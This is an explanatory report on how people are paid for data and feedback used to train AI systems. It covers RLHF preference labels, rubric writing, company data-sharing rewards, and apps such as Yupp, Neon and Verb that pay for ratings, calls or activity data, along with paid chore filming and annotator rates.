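# Paying people for data and feedback to AI systems: compensation, consent and the economics of alignment labour

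## What do people supply to AI developers, and in what forms are they paid?

Alignment labour is human work that shows an AI system how it should behave. People do it when they rate a chatbot's answers, write answers for it to imitate or grade its output against written criteria. Developers need this work because the first stage of building a language model only trains it to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, after that first stage. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. A later stage, post-training, turns such a model into an assistant, and much of the material for that stage comes from human judgement.

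AI developers get human judgement from annotators and users. Annotators produce labels, ratings or examples for pay, some for an hourly wage and others for a few cents per item. Users have their own purposes, such as drafting a letter or fixing a program, but their chats and ratings may also be used in training. Some users get a discount or free service in return for sharing this data, while most get nothing beyond the product itself. Developers can often substitute one group's contributions for the other's, so the terms they offer users also matter to annotators.

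### Commissioned work, volunteered feedback and by-product data

Commissioned work is work that a developer orders and pays for. The simplest form is a preference label, which records the answer a person judged best out of two or more to the same prompt. Annotators also write full answers for the model to imitate, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a hypothetical museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts to exhibit. Some of its criteria are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are looser principles, such as clear organisation.

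Developers usually buy this work through data vendors, which recruit and manage the annotators. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks and the developer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality.

Users volunteer feedback when a product asks for it. They click a thumb up or down under a reply, or choose between two replies shown side by side. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and the company uses people's choices to train its models. Elsewhere, companies may use the clicks only to compare models; Lambert notes that this depends on the application.

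By-product data comes from people using a product and is not made to train AI. It includes chats, coding sessions and recorded calls. Chat logs contain realistic requests, which are valuable even without ratings. They often also contain hints about response quality, such as when a user repeats a question, closes the tab, or keeps suggested code and moves on. These hints are ambiguous because a user can close a tab out of either satisfaction or disgust.

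These categories overlap. A user who tells a chatbot it made a mistake and pastes in the right answer has in effect written the kind of demonstration that vendors sell.

### One preference label, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a model is given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and generates two answers, one short and plain, the other longer and full of physics. An annotator reads both and picks the short one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the resulting record as the prompt x, the answers y1 and y2, and the choice Z. Some interfaces collect more detail, such as a rating on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the response to a binary choice before training on it.

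The record goes into the training of a reward model, which is a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

Suppose the short answer scores r1 = 2 and the long one r2 = 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the probability that a person prefers the short answer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

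Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people recorded more probable, and the adjustment is larger when the model had given the recorded choice a lower probability. In the example, a label for the short answer widens the gap between the scores by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. A label for the long answer narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73. A careless label that contradicts what the model has already learned therefore changes the scores almost three times as much as a careful label that confirms it. Developers can offset such errors by collecting more labels, but they have to pay for those labels too.

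Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to favour high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, so a few seconds of an annotator's judgement can influence a very large number of replies.

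*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for this method. The training used about 13,000 prompts for written demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

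The reward model is still only a proxy, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that annotators judge under instructions and time pressure and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. The answer they prefer is only the better of the two they were shown, and both may be wrong.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each training prompt comes with a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items. In one version, a grading model checks an answer against every item, and the reward depends on the weights of the items the answer satisfies. With three items weighted 5, 3 and 1, an answer that satisfies the first and last would earn 6 points out of 9. A developer can apply the same rubric to every new answer to the prompt, whereas a preference label records a single comparison between two answers. This is one reason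 an hour an expert spends writing rubrics can be worth much more to a developer than an hour of preference labelling.

### What each form of payment rewards

| Form of payment | What the person does to get it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | Logs hours on assigned tasks | Time |
| Piece rate | Completes a label, an answer or a recording | Volume |
| Bonus | Passes a quality check or meets a target | Quality, so far as the payer can measure it |
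| Credits | Shares data and spends the credit on a service | Permission, sometimes volume |
| Discount | Allows training on the data from a paid service | Permission, in proportion to use |
| Free access | Uses a product on terms that allow training | Permission |
| Share of revenue | Supplies data that goes on to earn money | Commercial value |
| Nothing | Clicks a rating, or leaves a sharing setting on | Nothing; the person's own motives do the work |

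The form of payment matters because reading two long answers carefully takes minutes, while choosing between them takes a second. At a hypothetical piece rate of 10 cents a label, an annotator who spends a minute on each earns $6 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds earns $18. An hourly wage removes this incentive to rush but creates one to work slowly, which employers then try to control with targets and monitoring. Under either scheme, the payer has trouble seeing effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a careless annotator as someone who flips a coin, and a single label chosen that way looks the same as one chosen carefully.

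Bonuses are meant to reward careful work directly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme in which every annotator gets a base salary, and those whose work passes a test on a sample of items also get a fixed bonus. The scheme depends on a good test, which is hard to build for preferences because reasonable people differ.

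In a data-sharing programme, a developer offers credits, discounts or free access to customers who let it train on their inputs and outputs. The developer is paying for permission to use whatever those customers happen to do. They have not promised to be careful, so the developer has to sort the useful sessions from the useless ones afterwards. Sharing revenue would in principle tie payment to what the data turns out to be worth, but a trained model combines many contributions, and tracing a sale back to one of them is difficult.

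The form of payment can also change along the supply chain. A developer may buy a dataset by the batch from a vendor that pays its annotators by the hour, so an annotator's wage and the price of a label are separate numbers. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

### From Mechanical Turk to paid experts

The modern trade in small judgement tasks dates from 2005, when Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where requesters posted short tasks, paid by the piece and could reject work they disliked. Machine-learning researchers quickly began using it, and its workers labelled the photographs in ImageNet, the dataset behind the advances in image recognition of the early 2010s. Most such tasks required little training and generally had a right answer, such as whether a picture showed a dog.

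Training language models required less clear-cut judgements, and at first only a few people supplied them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test on sensitive and harmful content, trained those who passed, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. This was more like managing a small staff than posting tasks on a marketplace. Demand for such work grew when ChatGPT followed later in 2022.

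By Lambert's account, AI now writes better example answers than most people can provide at scale, and it can produce a preference judgement for less than a cent. Leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but they increasingly recruit professionals for work that models cannot yet do reliably. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, had around 30,000 people on hourly pay, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Some write rubrics, which the column compares to designing the bar exam. By August 2026 the company was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly also turned to Juilliard music students and former investment bankers, according to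 Axios' *New gig alert* (2025).

Rubric writing may not remain exclusively human work either. *Rubrics as Rewards* used AI models to write its criteria because human-written sets were scarce and costly. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) compared model-generated rubrics with physician-written ones from a set of medical test questions. Training on the generated rubrics worked about as well for two of the three models tested. This was a narrow test, but it suggests that what experts can charge, like what annotators could charge before them, depends on how long developers need their work to train models.

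### Similar signals, different claims

A paid annotator and an unpaid user can produce identical records, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a choice between them. InstructGPT's training data combined contributions from both groups in single examples. Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and contractors ranked the answers. OpenAI paid the contractors but not the customers, who saw a recurring notice that their data could be used for training. As precautions, the researchers capped prompts at 200 per user and filtered out personally identifiable information.

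An annotator's claim to payment is a claim to wages, because someone else chose the task, wrote the instructions and can reject the result, and the annotator gave up hours they could have spent on another job. The legal questions are therefore about employment: whether the person is an employee or a contractor, which hours count as work, and who bears the cost of rejected work. Contractor status matters because US minimum-wage and overtime rules cover employees but generally not independent contractors.

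The user's claim concerns control over personal data. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a failing marriage has not worked for the developer, but has disclosed facts, sometimes about other people too, that an annotator working on an invented prompt never would. Data-protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, applies to those facts whether or not money changed hands. Even a fair discount leaves open whether the user's consent was valid.

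An annotator who records her own voice for pay is owed a wage and also keeps an interest in where the recording goes. A user who stops to compare two long answers has done a little unpaid work, but a few seconds of clicking gives only a weak claim to wages. Developers can't treat users and paid contractors as fully interchangeable, because users know what they wanted from their own prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and could guess wrong.

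## What do AI companies give users who share their chats and ratings?

AI companies mostly offer rewards for data that they have promised not to use without permission. OpenAI can train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user turns this off, so it has little reason to pay for them. Business customers often use the same models through an API, which lets their programs send requests directly to a model. Those requests may contain company code or messages from the customer's clients, and by default neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on them. Both companies have offered business customers free usage or discounts in return for permission to train on this data.

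The offers differ in who may join and how easily a customer can leave. The main terms are in OpenAI's September 2026 help page *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* and xAI's *Free Credits Program*.

| Company | Who may join | What they share | What they get | Leaving, and data already shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
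| OpenAI | API customers, except Enterprise and zero-retention accounts; only some qualify for the reward | Prompts and answers from the projects they choose | Free tokens every day | The owner can opt out at any time; no promise to delete earlier data |
| Anthropic | Organisations on prepaid billing; others by arrangement | All members' sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent | Nothing now; a 30% discount in 2025 | An administrator can leave at any time; Anthropic keeps earlier sessions for up to two years |
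| Google | Developers who use the Gemini API without paying | Prompts and answers | Free use within limits | Moving to the paid service protects later requests |
| xAI (apparently ended) | Teams in eligible countries that had already spent $5 | The team's API requests | $150 a month in credits | A team could not opt out again |

The customer who accepts the reward often did not write the data. A tutoring company that joins OpenAI's programme, for example, gets free tokens for its pupils' conversations with its app. The company must get the right permissions itself and confirm to OpenAI that it has them. In Anthropic's programme, one administrator enrols every member of an organisation. Anthropic informs the members, but any discount went towards the organisation's bill rather than to its programmers.

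### OpenAI's free tokens

In December 2024 OpenAI began giving some customers a daily allowance of free tokens if they shared their prompts and answers. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, and API customers pay for them by the million. OpenAI planned to stop the offer at the end of April 2025, but its *Good News! Extended* announced that the offer would continue and that customers would get 30 days' notice before it ended.

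The allowance on the September 2026 help page is 1 million tokens a day across a group of larger models and 10 million across a group of smaller ones. Customers in the lowest two of five usage tiers, which rise with an organisation's spending, get a quarter of each amount (250,000 and 2.5 million). OpenAI cut the five tiers to three in October, according to its *Changelog*, so these numbers may have changed.

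OpenAI checks each request against the customer's running total for the day and charges for the whole request if it would take the total over the quota. In the help page's example, a customer who has used 975,000 of a million free tokens sends a request of 30,000. Only 5,000 of those tokens are over the limit, but the customer pays for all 30,000, which costs 15 cents at $5 per million tokens, and the last 25,000 free tokens go unused. The rule is harsher for customers with small quotas and long requests. Someone with 250,000 free tokens who sends requests of 150,000 gets one free request a day.

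The allowance's value depends on the model and on the mix of input (the tokens the model reads) and output (the tokens it writes), because output costs more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-5.5, in the group of larger models, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra, in the group of smaller ones, cost $2 and $12. A customer with the full allowance who used all of it on these two models would save the following amounts in a day.

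| Mix of tokens | 1 million on GPT-5.5 | 10 million on GPT-5.6 Terra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input | $5 | $20 | $25 |
| 80% input, 20% output | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| All output | $30 | $120 | $150 |

No customer can reach the full $150, because every request contains some input. The eligible models also include o1, a 2024 model whose output cost $60 per million tokens. Using it instead of GPT-5.5 would raise the ceiling to $180, though few developers would want to. A customer on the lower quotas would save at most $37.50 with the two newer models, or $12.50 with the 80/20 mix.

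Even these amounts overstate the benefit to many customers. The help page lists no GPT-6 model, although OpenAI released the first one at the start of September. By November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A developer who would otherwise have bought a million GPT-6.2 Sol tokens, in the 80/20 mix, saves $3.60 by using free GPT-5.5 tokens but gets an older model.

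The list price is also a poor guide to what the tokens cost OpenAI. OpenAI sells the same tokens at half price to customers who accept batch processing, so its own costs are presumably well below the standard rate. It also gives away credits without asking for data. In October 2026 it began offering eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in API credits as a subscription benefit. Free tokens attract and keep customers, which may be worth something to OpenAI even if it learns nothing from their data.

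The allowance also doesn't depend on how useful the data is to OpenAI. A company that sorts thousands of near-identical complaints gets as much per token as one whose programmers correct a model's mistakes on an unusual problem. OpenAI receives all the traffic from the projects that a customer has opted in, even after the free tokens run out, so a company that sends 100 million tokens a day shares all of them and gets at most 11 million free. If it moves its work to a model outside the offer, it still shares its data but gets no free tokens.

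Some customers barely notice the reward. In *Anyone getting underbilled for 3.6 terra?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer could not see why the bill was so low for recent usage that, by their calculation, should have cost about $20. The developer had opted in to data sharing, and the free tokens had covered nearly all of the usage.

OpenAI has offered two other rewards, but it is phasing out the services behind both. Customers who shared their evaluations, which test how well a model does a particular job, could run up to seven a week for free. OpenAI scheduled the evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026. Customers who shared data from reinforcement fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains a copy of a model further on a customer's own task, paid less to use the resulting model. For a fine-tuned o4-mini, sharing halved the price, from $4 to $2 for input and from $16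 to $8 for output. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The November price list no longer includes the reduced rate.

### Discounts, credits and free tiers

Anthropic's Development Partner Program covers Claude Code sessions, but not conversations in Claude's chat apps or API requests unrelated to Claude Code. This data is narrower and probably richer, since a session can include the programmer's instructions, the code, the agent's attempts and the corrections that follow.

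In 2025 Anthropic gave participating organisations 30% off eligible usage. For cache reads, which are input stored from an earlier request, the discount was 9 cents per million tokens. Anthropic said at the time that the discount would run until 31 July 2025 and end early if an organisation left. A percentage discount benefits heavy users more than a fixed quota does. A team with $10,000 of eligible usage a month would have saved $3,000, and a team with $100,000 would have saved $30,000.

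Anthropic now lists no reward and describes participation as a voluntary way to improve Claude's coding and help shape its future. That may be enough for some organisations, since they depend on the product and would benefit if it learned from their kind of work. It is hard to say whether the discount made a difference without figures on how many joined before and after it ended.

xAI's offer was simpler, and for a small developer it was generous. Once a team had spent $5, its administrator could turn on data sharing and receive $150 in credits every month. The catch was that the choice was permanent for that team, although the company could keep other teams out. The offer has probably ended. yangmao-ai's *Grok API free credits* (2026), a guide to free-credit offers and not a strong source, advised developers in June to treat it as over unless their own account still showed it.

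By 2025, Google let developers use the Gemini API free, within limits, if they agreed that it could use their prompts and the answers to improve its products and that human reviewers could read some of them. Google did not use paying developers' data to improve its products. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, it applied the paid service's data terms to free use as well. Elsewhere, developers had to pay for that protection, which might cost a small project a few dollars a month.

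Users usually earn nothing for rating answers, even though one click can share much more than the rating. If an organisation's owner has enabled feedback, a member who clicks thumbs down in OpenAI's Playground can send OpenAI the whole conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. Google's *Feedback* has similar terms for AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its models. A vote between two answers sends Google the prompts, any uploaded media, both answers, the user's choice and technical details such as the model's settings. Google describes feedback as voluntary and asks people not to give it on conversations that contain personal or confidential information.

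### Yupp: cash for comparing answers

Yupp, a start-up founded in 2024 by Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne, tried paying ordinary users for their ratings. It opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors (SiliconANGLE, *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform*, 2025). The largest backer was a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also invested.

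The case for paying was partly about fairness. In a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp*, the investors complained that people who rate answers seldom learn whether anyone uses their feedback or benefit from it themselves. They expected blockchains (shared digital ledgers) to make small rewards easier to pay and to let AI developers check where a rating came from.

A Yupp user spent credits to send a request and saw answers from two or more of the 500-plus models available. The user chose the better answer, gave reasons such as clarity or accuracy, and scratched a digital card to reveal a reward, usually between 0 and 250 credits (up to 25 cents). Users could spend their credits on more requests or, once they had 5,000 ($5), cash out through services such as PayPal or in cryptocurrency, up to $10 a day and $50 a month.

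The journalist Amanda Caswell tested Yupp for Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* and estimated that it paid roughly $1 to $5 an hour. That is less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, although Yupp's users were not employees. She also reported making $6 in about 30 minutes, or $12 an hour, which doesn't fit her estimate. At 250 credits a card, earning $6 would take 24 cards, or one every 75 seconds, before subtracting the cost of the requests. The site also gave bonuses for regular use, and these or some other one-off reward may explain the gap. Her lower range is the safer guide for regular users, who would reach the monthly cap after ten hours at $5 an hour.

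Yupp promised more credits for better feedback. Caswell found she earned more when she selected more feedback options, but the amounts seemed so random that two equally useful ratings could earn very different rewards. Users therefore get little indication of whether reading carefully earns them more.

Yupp sold the ratings to AI developers. They were cheap to collect, since a 25-cent card cost a quarter or less of Lambert's price for a commissioned preference label. But Yupp signed up 1.3 million users, and if all of them had earned the monthly maximum, the company would have owed them $65 million a month, about twice as much as it had raised in total.

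On 31 March 2026, less than ten months after the launch, the company announced that it would close. According to Nico in *Paid to use AI*, an edition of the start-up newsletter Failory, it was by then collecting millions of preference labels a month, and several AI labs were paying for access. The founders blamed a change in what AI developers wanted. Developers were focusing more on agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, and a quick choice between two chat replies reveals little about how well an agent has done such a task. Developers were also buying more training data from experts and relying less on the general public.

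Spending elsewhere supports the founders' account, although founders have an obvious reason to blame the market for a failure. By August 2026, Mercor was paying the professionals it recruits as much as Yupp's entire funding about every eight days. Nico also sees a problem with the product itself, because comparing several answers is fun at first but most people eventually want one system that works.

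### Arena: access without cash

Arena doesn't pay its users, but it lets them use models that might otherwise require a subscription. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, which then shortened its name to Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a public ranking.

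Giving users access to AI models is a cheap way to pay for their votes. At GPT-5.5's list price, two 500-token answers cost about 3 cents, plus a little for the prompt. Yupp had to cover similar costs, plus another 10 cents for a 100-credit card. Arena's visitors also come because they want an answer to their question or are curious about the models, even when their votes earn nothing.

Yupp closed while Arena carried on, but this is weak evidence about whether cash rewards can work. Arena had a two-year head start, and AI companies were already citing its rankings when they launched new models. Yupp offered free access as well as cash, and users signed up in large numbers. Its founders said it closed because too few AI developers needed its users' ratings.

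## Can people sell recordings and activity data from their own lives?

Yupp paid people to judge AI models' answers. Other start-ups pay for records of ordinary life, such as phone calls, shopping habits and housework. Many are brokers, which collect data from a large number of people and license it to AI developers. People can sell their data this way, but the offers that pay close to a wage usually require some work.

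### How a pay-for-data app works

The user installs an app and lets it record calls or log activity on their phone. The company behind the app cleans the data, for example by removing names and phone numbers. It pools many users' records, because an AI developer has little use for one person's calls, and licenses the pool to one or more developers. Some apps pay users at a rate announced in advance, and others pay only once the company finds a buyer. The company keeps what remains of the licence fees after paying its users and covering the cost of cleaning, storing and checking the data.

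A company's profit on a recording depends heavily on how many times it can license it. At the rates that the call-recording app Neon offered in 2025, a one-hour call between two users cost the company $36, or $18 for each user. Neon would have had to charge a single buyer more than $36 to make any money, but it could have covered the users' pay by charging four buyers $9 each. The users would have earned the same either way. Neon has announced how many hours it has licensed but not the price, so its users can't work out what share of the income they receive.

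### Neon: phone calls at up to 30 cents a minute

The Neon app launched in September 2025. It paid users 30 cents a minute to record calls with other Neon users and 15 cents a minute for calls with anyone else, up to $30 a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025). The table shows what a user could have earned in a 30-day month, excluding the bonuses Neon also paid for referrals.

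| Calls each day | Pay per day | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes with people who don't use Neon | $3 | $90 |
| 10 minutes with a Neon user, 10 with other people | $4.50 | $135 |
| 60 minutes with Neon users | $18 | $540 |
| 100 minutes or more with Neon users | $30 | $900 |

For someone who would have made the calls anyway, $90 or $135 is a noticeable sum. Earning more takes a lot of talking, and one reader of the Apple news site 9to5Mac planned to treat it as a job, suggesting that two friends could discuss pretend situations for an hour a day and make $900 a month. An hour a day would actually earn each of them $540, but $18 an hour is well above the US federal minimum wage. Staged calls are a worse deal for the buyer. Infopackets' *App Pays Users to Record Their Voice Calls* describes the aim as capturing real examples of what people say and how they say it, and two friends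 filling an hour for money may not talk the way they normally do.

Neon rose from 476th on 18 September to second the following Wednesday in the social networking category of Apple's US App Store, according to Dexerto's *Top social media app lets you sell your phone calls*. By then, Neon had raised only $1.5 million, enough to pay 50,000 people the daily maximum for one day, and had not yet closed a deal with an AI lab.

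Neon said it recorded only its own user's side of a call unless the other person also used the app. In TechCrunch's *Neon, the No. 2 Social App on the Apple App Store*, the privacy lawyer Jennifer Daniels said this was a way to avoid wiretap laws, because many US states require both parties to agree to a recording. Tom's Guide's *Neon app that sold recorded phone calls for AI training* reports that when TechCrunch tried the app, neither the caller nor the person called got a warning about recording. Users who deleted the app without closing their account could still be recorded when other Neon users called them.

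About a week after Neon launched, TechCrunch found that any logged-in user could access other users' phone numbers, the numbers they had called, their recordings and the transcripts, according to Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered*. Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down on 25 September. He told users that the service was pausing but didn't mention the flaw.

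Some of the transcripts that TechCrunch read seemed to come from covert recordings of in-person conversations, according to Aiello's *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (2026). Nobody has established how common this was, but payment by the minute gives users a reason to record covertly, because they earn the same whether or not the other person agreed to be recorded.

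Neon relaunched in early November 2025. Kiam told Aiello that before the leak the company had never done penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system. It then brought in outside experts, reviewed its code line by line and hired one of the experts as chief technology officer. Kiam said the app soon climbed back to third place in the App Store.

In March 2026 Neon announced that it had raised over $25 million more in equity and credit. It had closed its first deal with an AI lab in January and had since licensed more than 400,000 hours of audio to five labs. It had also started offering recordings of video calls. The company said it had made over 100,000 payments to users but did not say how large they were. If every licensed hour came from a separate two-person call paid at the 2025 rate, users would have earned $14.4 million, or $144 per payment. The real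 figure may be much lower, because the 400,000 hours may count a recording once for each lab that licensed it, and Neon may have changed its rates.

Neon now says that it records only when everyone on the call is a consenting user. The App Store listing from Neon Mobile, the company behind the app, offers pay for calls with other Neon users and no longer mentions a lower rate for calls with anyone else. At the old rates, the person in the table's first row would now earn nothing and the one in the second row would earn $90. The consent rule is an improvement for the people Neon's users call, if the company can enforce it. Neon also promises in the listing to anonymise everything, although it discloses in its privacy label that the app may link contact details, content and sensitive information to a user's identity. These statements are compatible, because Neon has to know whom to pay and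 can remove names before a sale. But another leak like the first would expose the data Neon holds, even if the company removes names from what it sells.

### Verb: a marketplace for phone activity

Verb buys a record of what people do on their phones. Generation Lab, a youth polling company, launched the first version in May 2025 and offered people $50 or more a month to install a tracker, according to Axios' *Gen Z's new side hustle* (2025). NDTV reported that the tracker followed browsing, purchases and streaming but not bank activity. The company used the data to build a "digital twin" of each person for market research.

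Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* describes a marketplace that Verb opened in August 2026, where people set their own price for their data. Verb's tracker collects activity such as shopping habits and social media use. Users can switch off whole categories, including their searches, but they can charge more if they share more. Verb suggests a price based on what they share. Any company the user hasn't blocked can buy the data, and Verb's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers.

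The marketplace gives users more control than Neon's fixed rate, but less certainty about what they will earn. The earlier offer of $50 a month came to at least $600 a year, while a user in the marketplace can ask for $50 or $500 and may sell nothing. Users can also block particular companies, but they are unlikely to have blocked a buyer they have never heard of.

Verb says it excludes passwords, text messages and health data from its analysis, but its tracker may still collect them. Searches and purchases can also reveal an illness without any medical records. Beschloss acknowledges the risk of a breach and says the company designed the platform with that risk in mind.

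### Filming chores for robots

Robot developers are willing to pay more for some records of daily life. The web has plenty of text but far less close-up footage of how people grip a cup or fold a shirt. Instawork, a staffing app, pays people roughly $13 to $25 an hour to record household tasks, and up to $50 for some recordings, according to Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*. Claru's *Household Chores Video Capture* (2026) offered US contributors a flat $15 an hour for similar footage. DoorDash pays some couriers to film themselves loading a dishwasher or to record a conversation in Spanish, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026).

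Instawork gave Salvador Arciga, a gig worker in Los Angeles, a headband with a phone mount and paid him $80 for two hours of footage of him washing dishes and cleaning his kitchen. He told The Star (*Why people in LA are strapping cameras to their bodies*, 2026) that he needed to do the chores anyway. That makes these jobs attractive, but filming makes housework slower and fussier. Some Instawork jobs use five cameras, on the head, chest and both wrists. The worker has to keep both hands in view, maintain even lighting and avoid reflective surfaces, and Instawork doesn't pay for footage it rejects. Arciga earned $40 per hour of footage, but if fetching the headband and setting up took him another hour, he made about $27 per hour of work.

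These jobs are closer to commissioned work than to by-product data, but buyers want some of the qualities of both. Claru asks for "real, lived-in scenes", while Instawork's rules require people to behave as if they were on a film set. Variety matters too. Shawn Shen, chief executive of Memories.ai, which supplies first-person video to robot developers, says two people making coffee in different kitchens can both provide useful footage. A newcomer with an unusual kitchen may therefore have more to offer than someone who has already filmed the same kitchen many times.

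Memories.ai launched its own platform for paid recording in November 2026, as Shao reported in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026). The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing, and it wants ten million by March 2027. At Claru's $15 an hour, the first million hours would have cost $15 million, nearly all of the $16 million Memories.ai has raised. Either its customers are covering much of the cost or most contributors earn far less than $15 an hour. Lower pay is plausible because the platform is global and wages in many countries are much lower than in Los Angeles.

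### Why earlier attempts struggled, and the case for selling

Start-ups tried to pay consumers for data well before AI labs became major buyers, but few had much success, partly because an individual's data is worth little outside a large pool. Vana, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has more than a million users, and a typical user has received a few dollars, according to Quartz. Reddit, by contrast, gets about $60 million a year from Google for its users' posts. In 2024, Vana tried to give individuals some of that bargaining power by letting Reddit users pool their data and offer it to AI developers or to Reddit itself. Users could also try to negotiate with the platforms directly, but Axios' *New wallet app lets users store their own training data* (2025) notes that platforms may be unwilling or legally unable to sell the data.

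Buyers were also scarce. Datacy, a browser extension, paid users only after it had matched their data to a brand that wanted it. CitizenMe, an app that paid for surveys, told a dissatisfied user that paid places could fill up quickly. Reviews of Rita Data, a similar service, include one from a happy user nearing a second withdrawal and two from people who couldn't withdraw any money. These reviews are too few to show how often that happened, but an app that signs up sellers faster than buyers will disappoint many sellers.

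Payment can also lower data quality. CitizenMe's dissatisfied user complained that others rushed to get paid and didn't read the questions. A company that pays each person a few dollars can't spend much on checking whether that person's answers or phone calls are genuine. If it doesn't check, developers have less reason to buy the data, and prices fall for honest sellers too.

Finally, the seller bears most of the privacy risk. A buyer may share a recording or expose it in a breach, and a refund would not make it private again. Neon returned to the App Store about six weeks after its leak and raised $25 million within months, but its users could not replace their voices or take back what they had said.

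One argument for these apps is that companies already spend billions on consumer data from apps, advertisers and data brokers, but the people it describes rarely receive anything. Beschloss argues that users should know exactly what they are handing over and feel good about what they get for it. An offer that states a price and lists the categories users can switch off is easier to judge than a paragraph about "improving our services". For someone short of money, $50 or $100 a month also matters.

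This argument works better for shopping histories than for phone calls. Apps and advertisers already trade shopping data, so a user who sells it through Verb gets some money for information that others may hold anyway, although the sale doesn't stop them from collecting it. Most people's phone calls weren't for sale before Neon offered to buy them, so its users gave up privacy they still had. Their calls could also contain other people's secrets, which raises the separate problem of whether those people consented.

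Paid filming can offer clearer terms than either. Arciga knew when the camera was running, what the footage was for and how much he would earn. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India for $90 a month. She had worn a camera at work three times when a reporter for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) told her that the recordings were for training robots to do her job. She said nobody at the factory had told her this.

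## What do paid annotators earn, and what sets the rates?

In 2026, companies advertised annotation work at rates from $6 to $400 an hour. The lowest rate was for general labelling open to people in most countries, and the highest was for some American lawyers. Few annotators earn close to the top rate, and even well-paid experts often get only a few hours of work a week, so their earnings depend as much on how many paid hours they get as on the rate.

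### From developer to annotator

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge AI, micro1 and Scale AI's Outlier platform among the data vendors that find workers for OpenAI, Meta and other developers. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers and traced how an order reaches them. A developer notices that its model is weak at chemistry, say, and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the work stops while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then order more, change the instructions or switch to another vendor.

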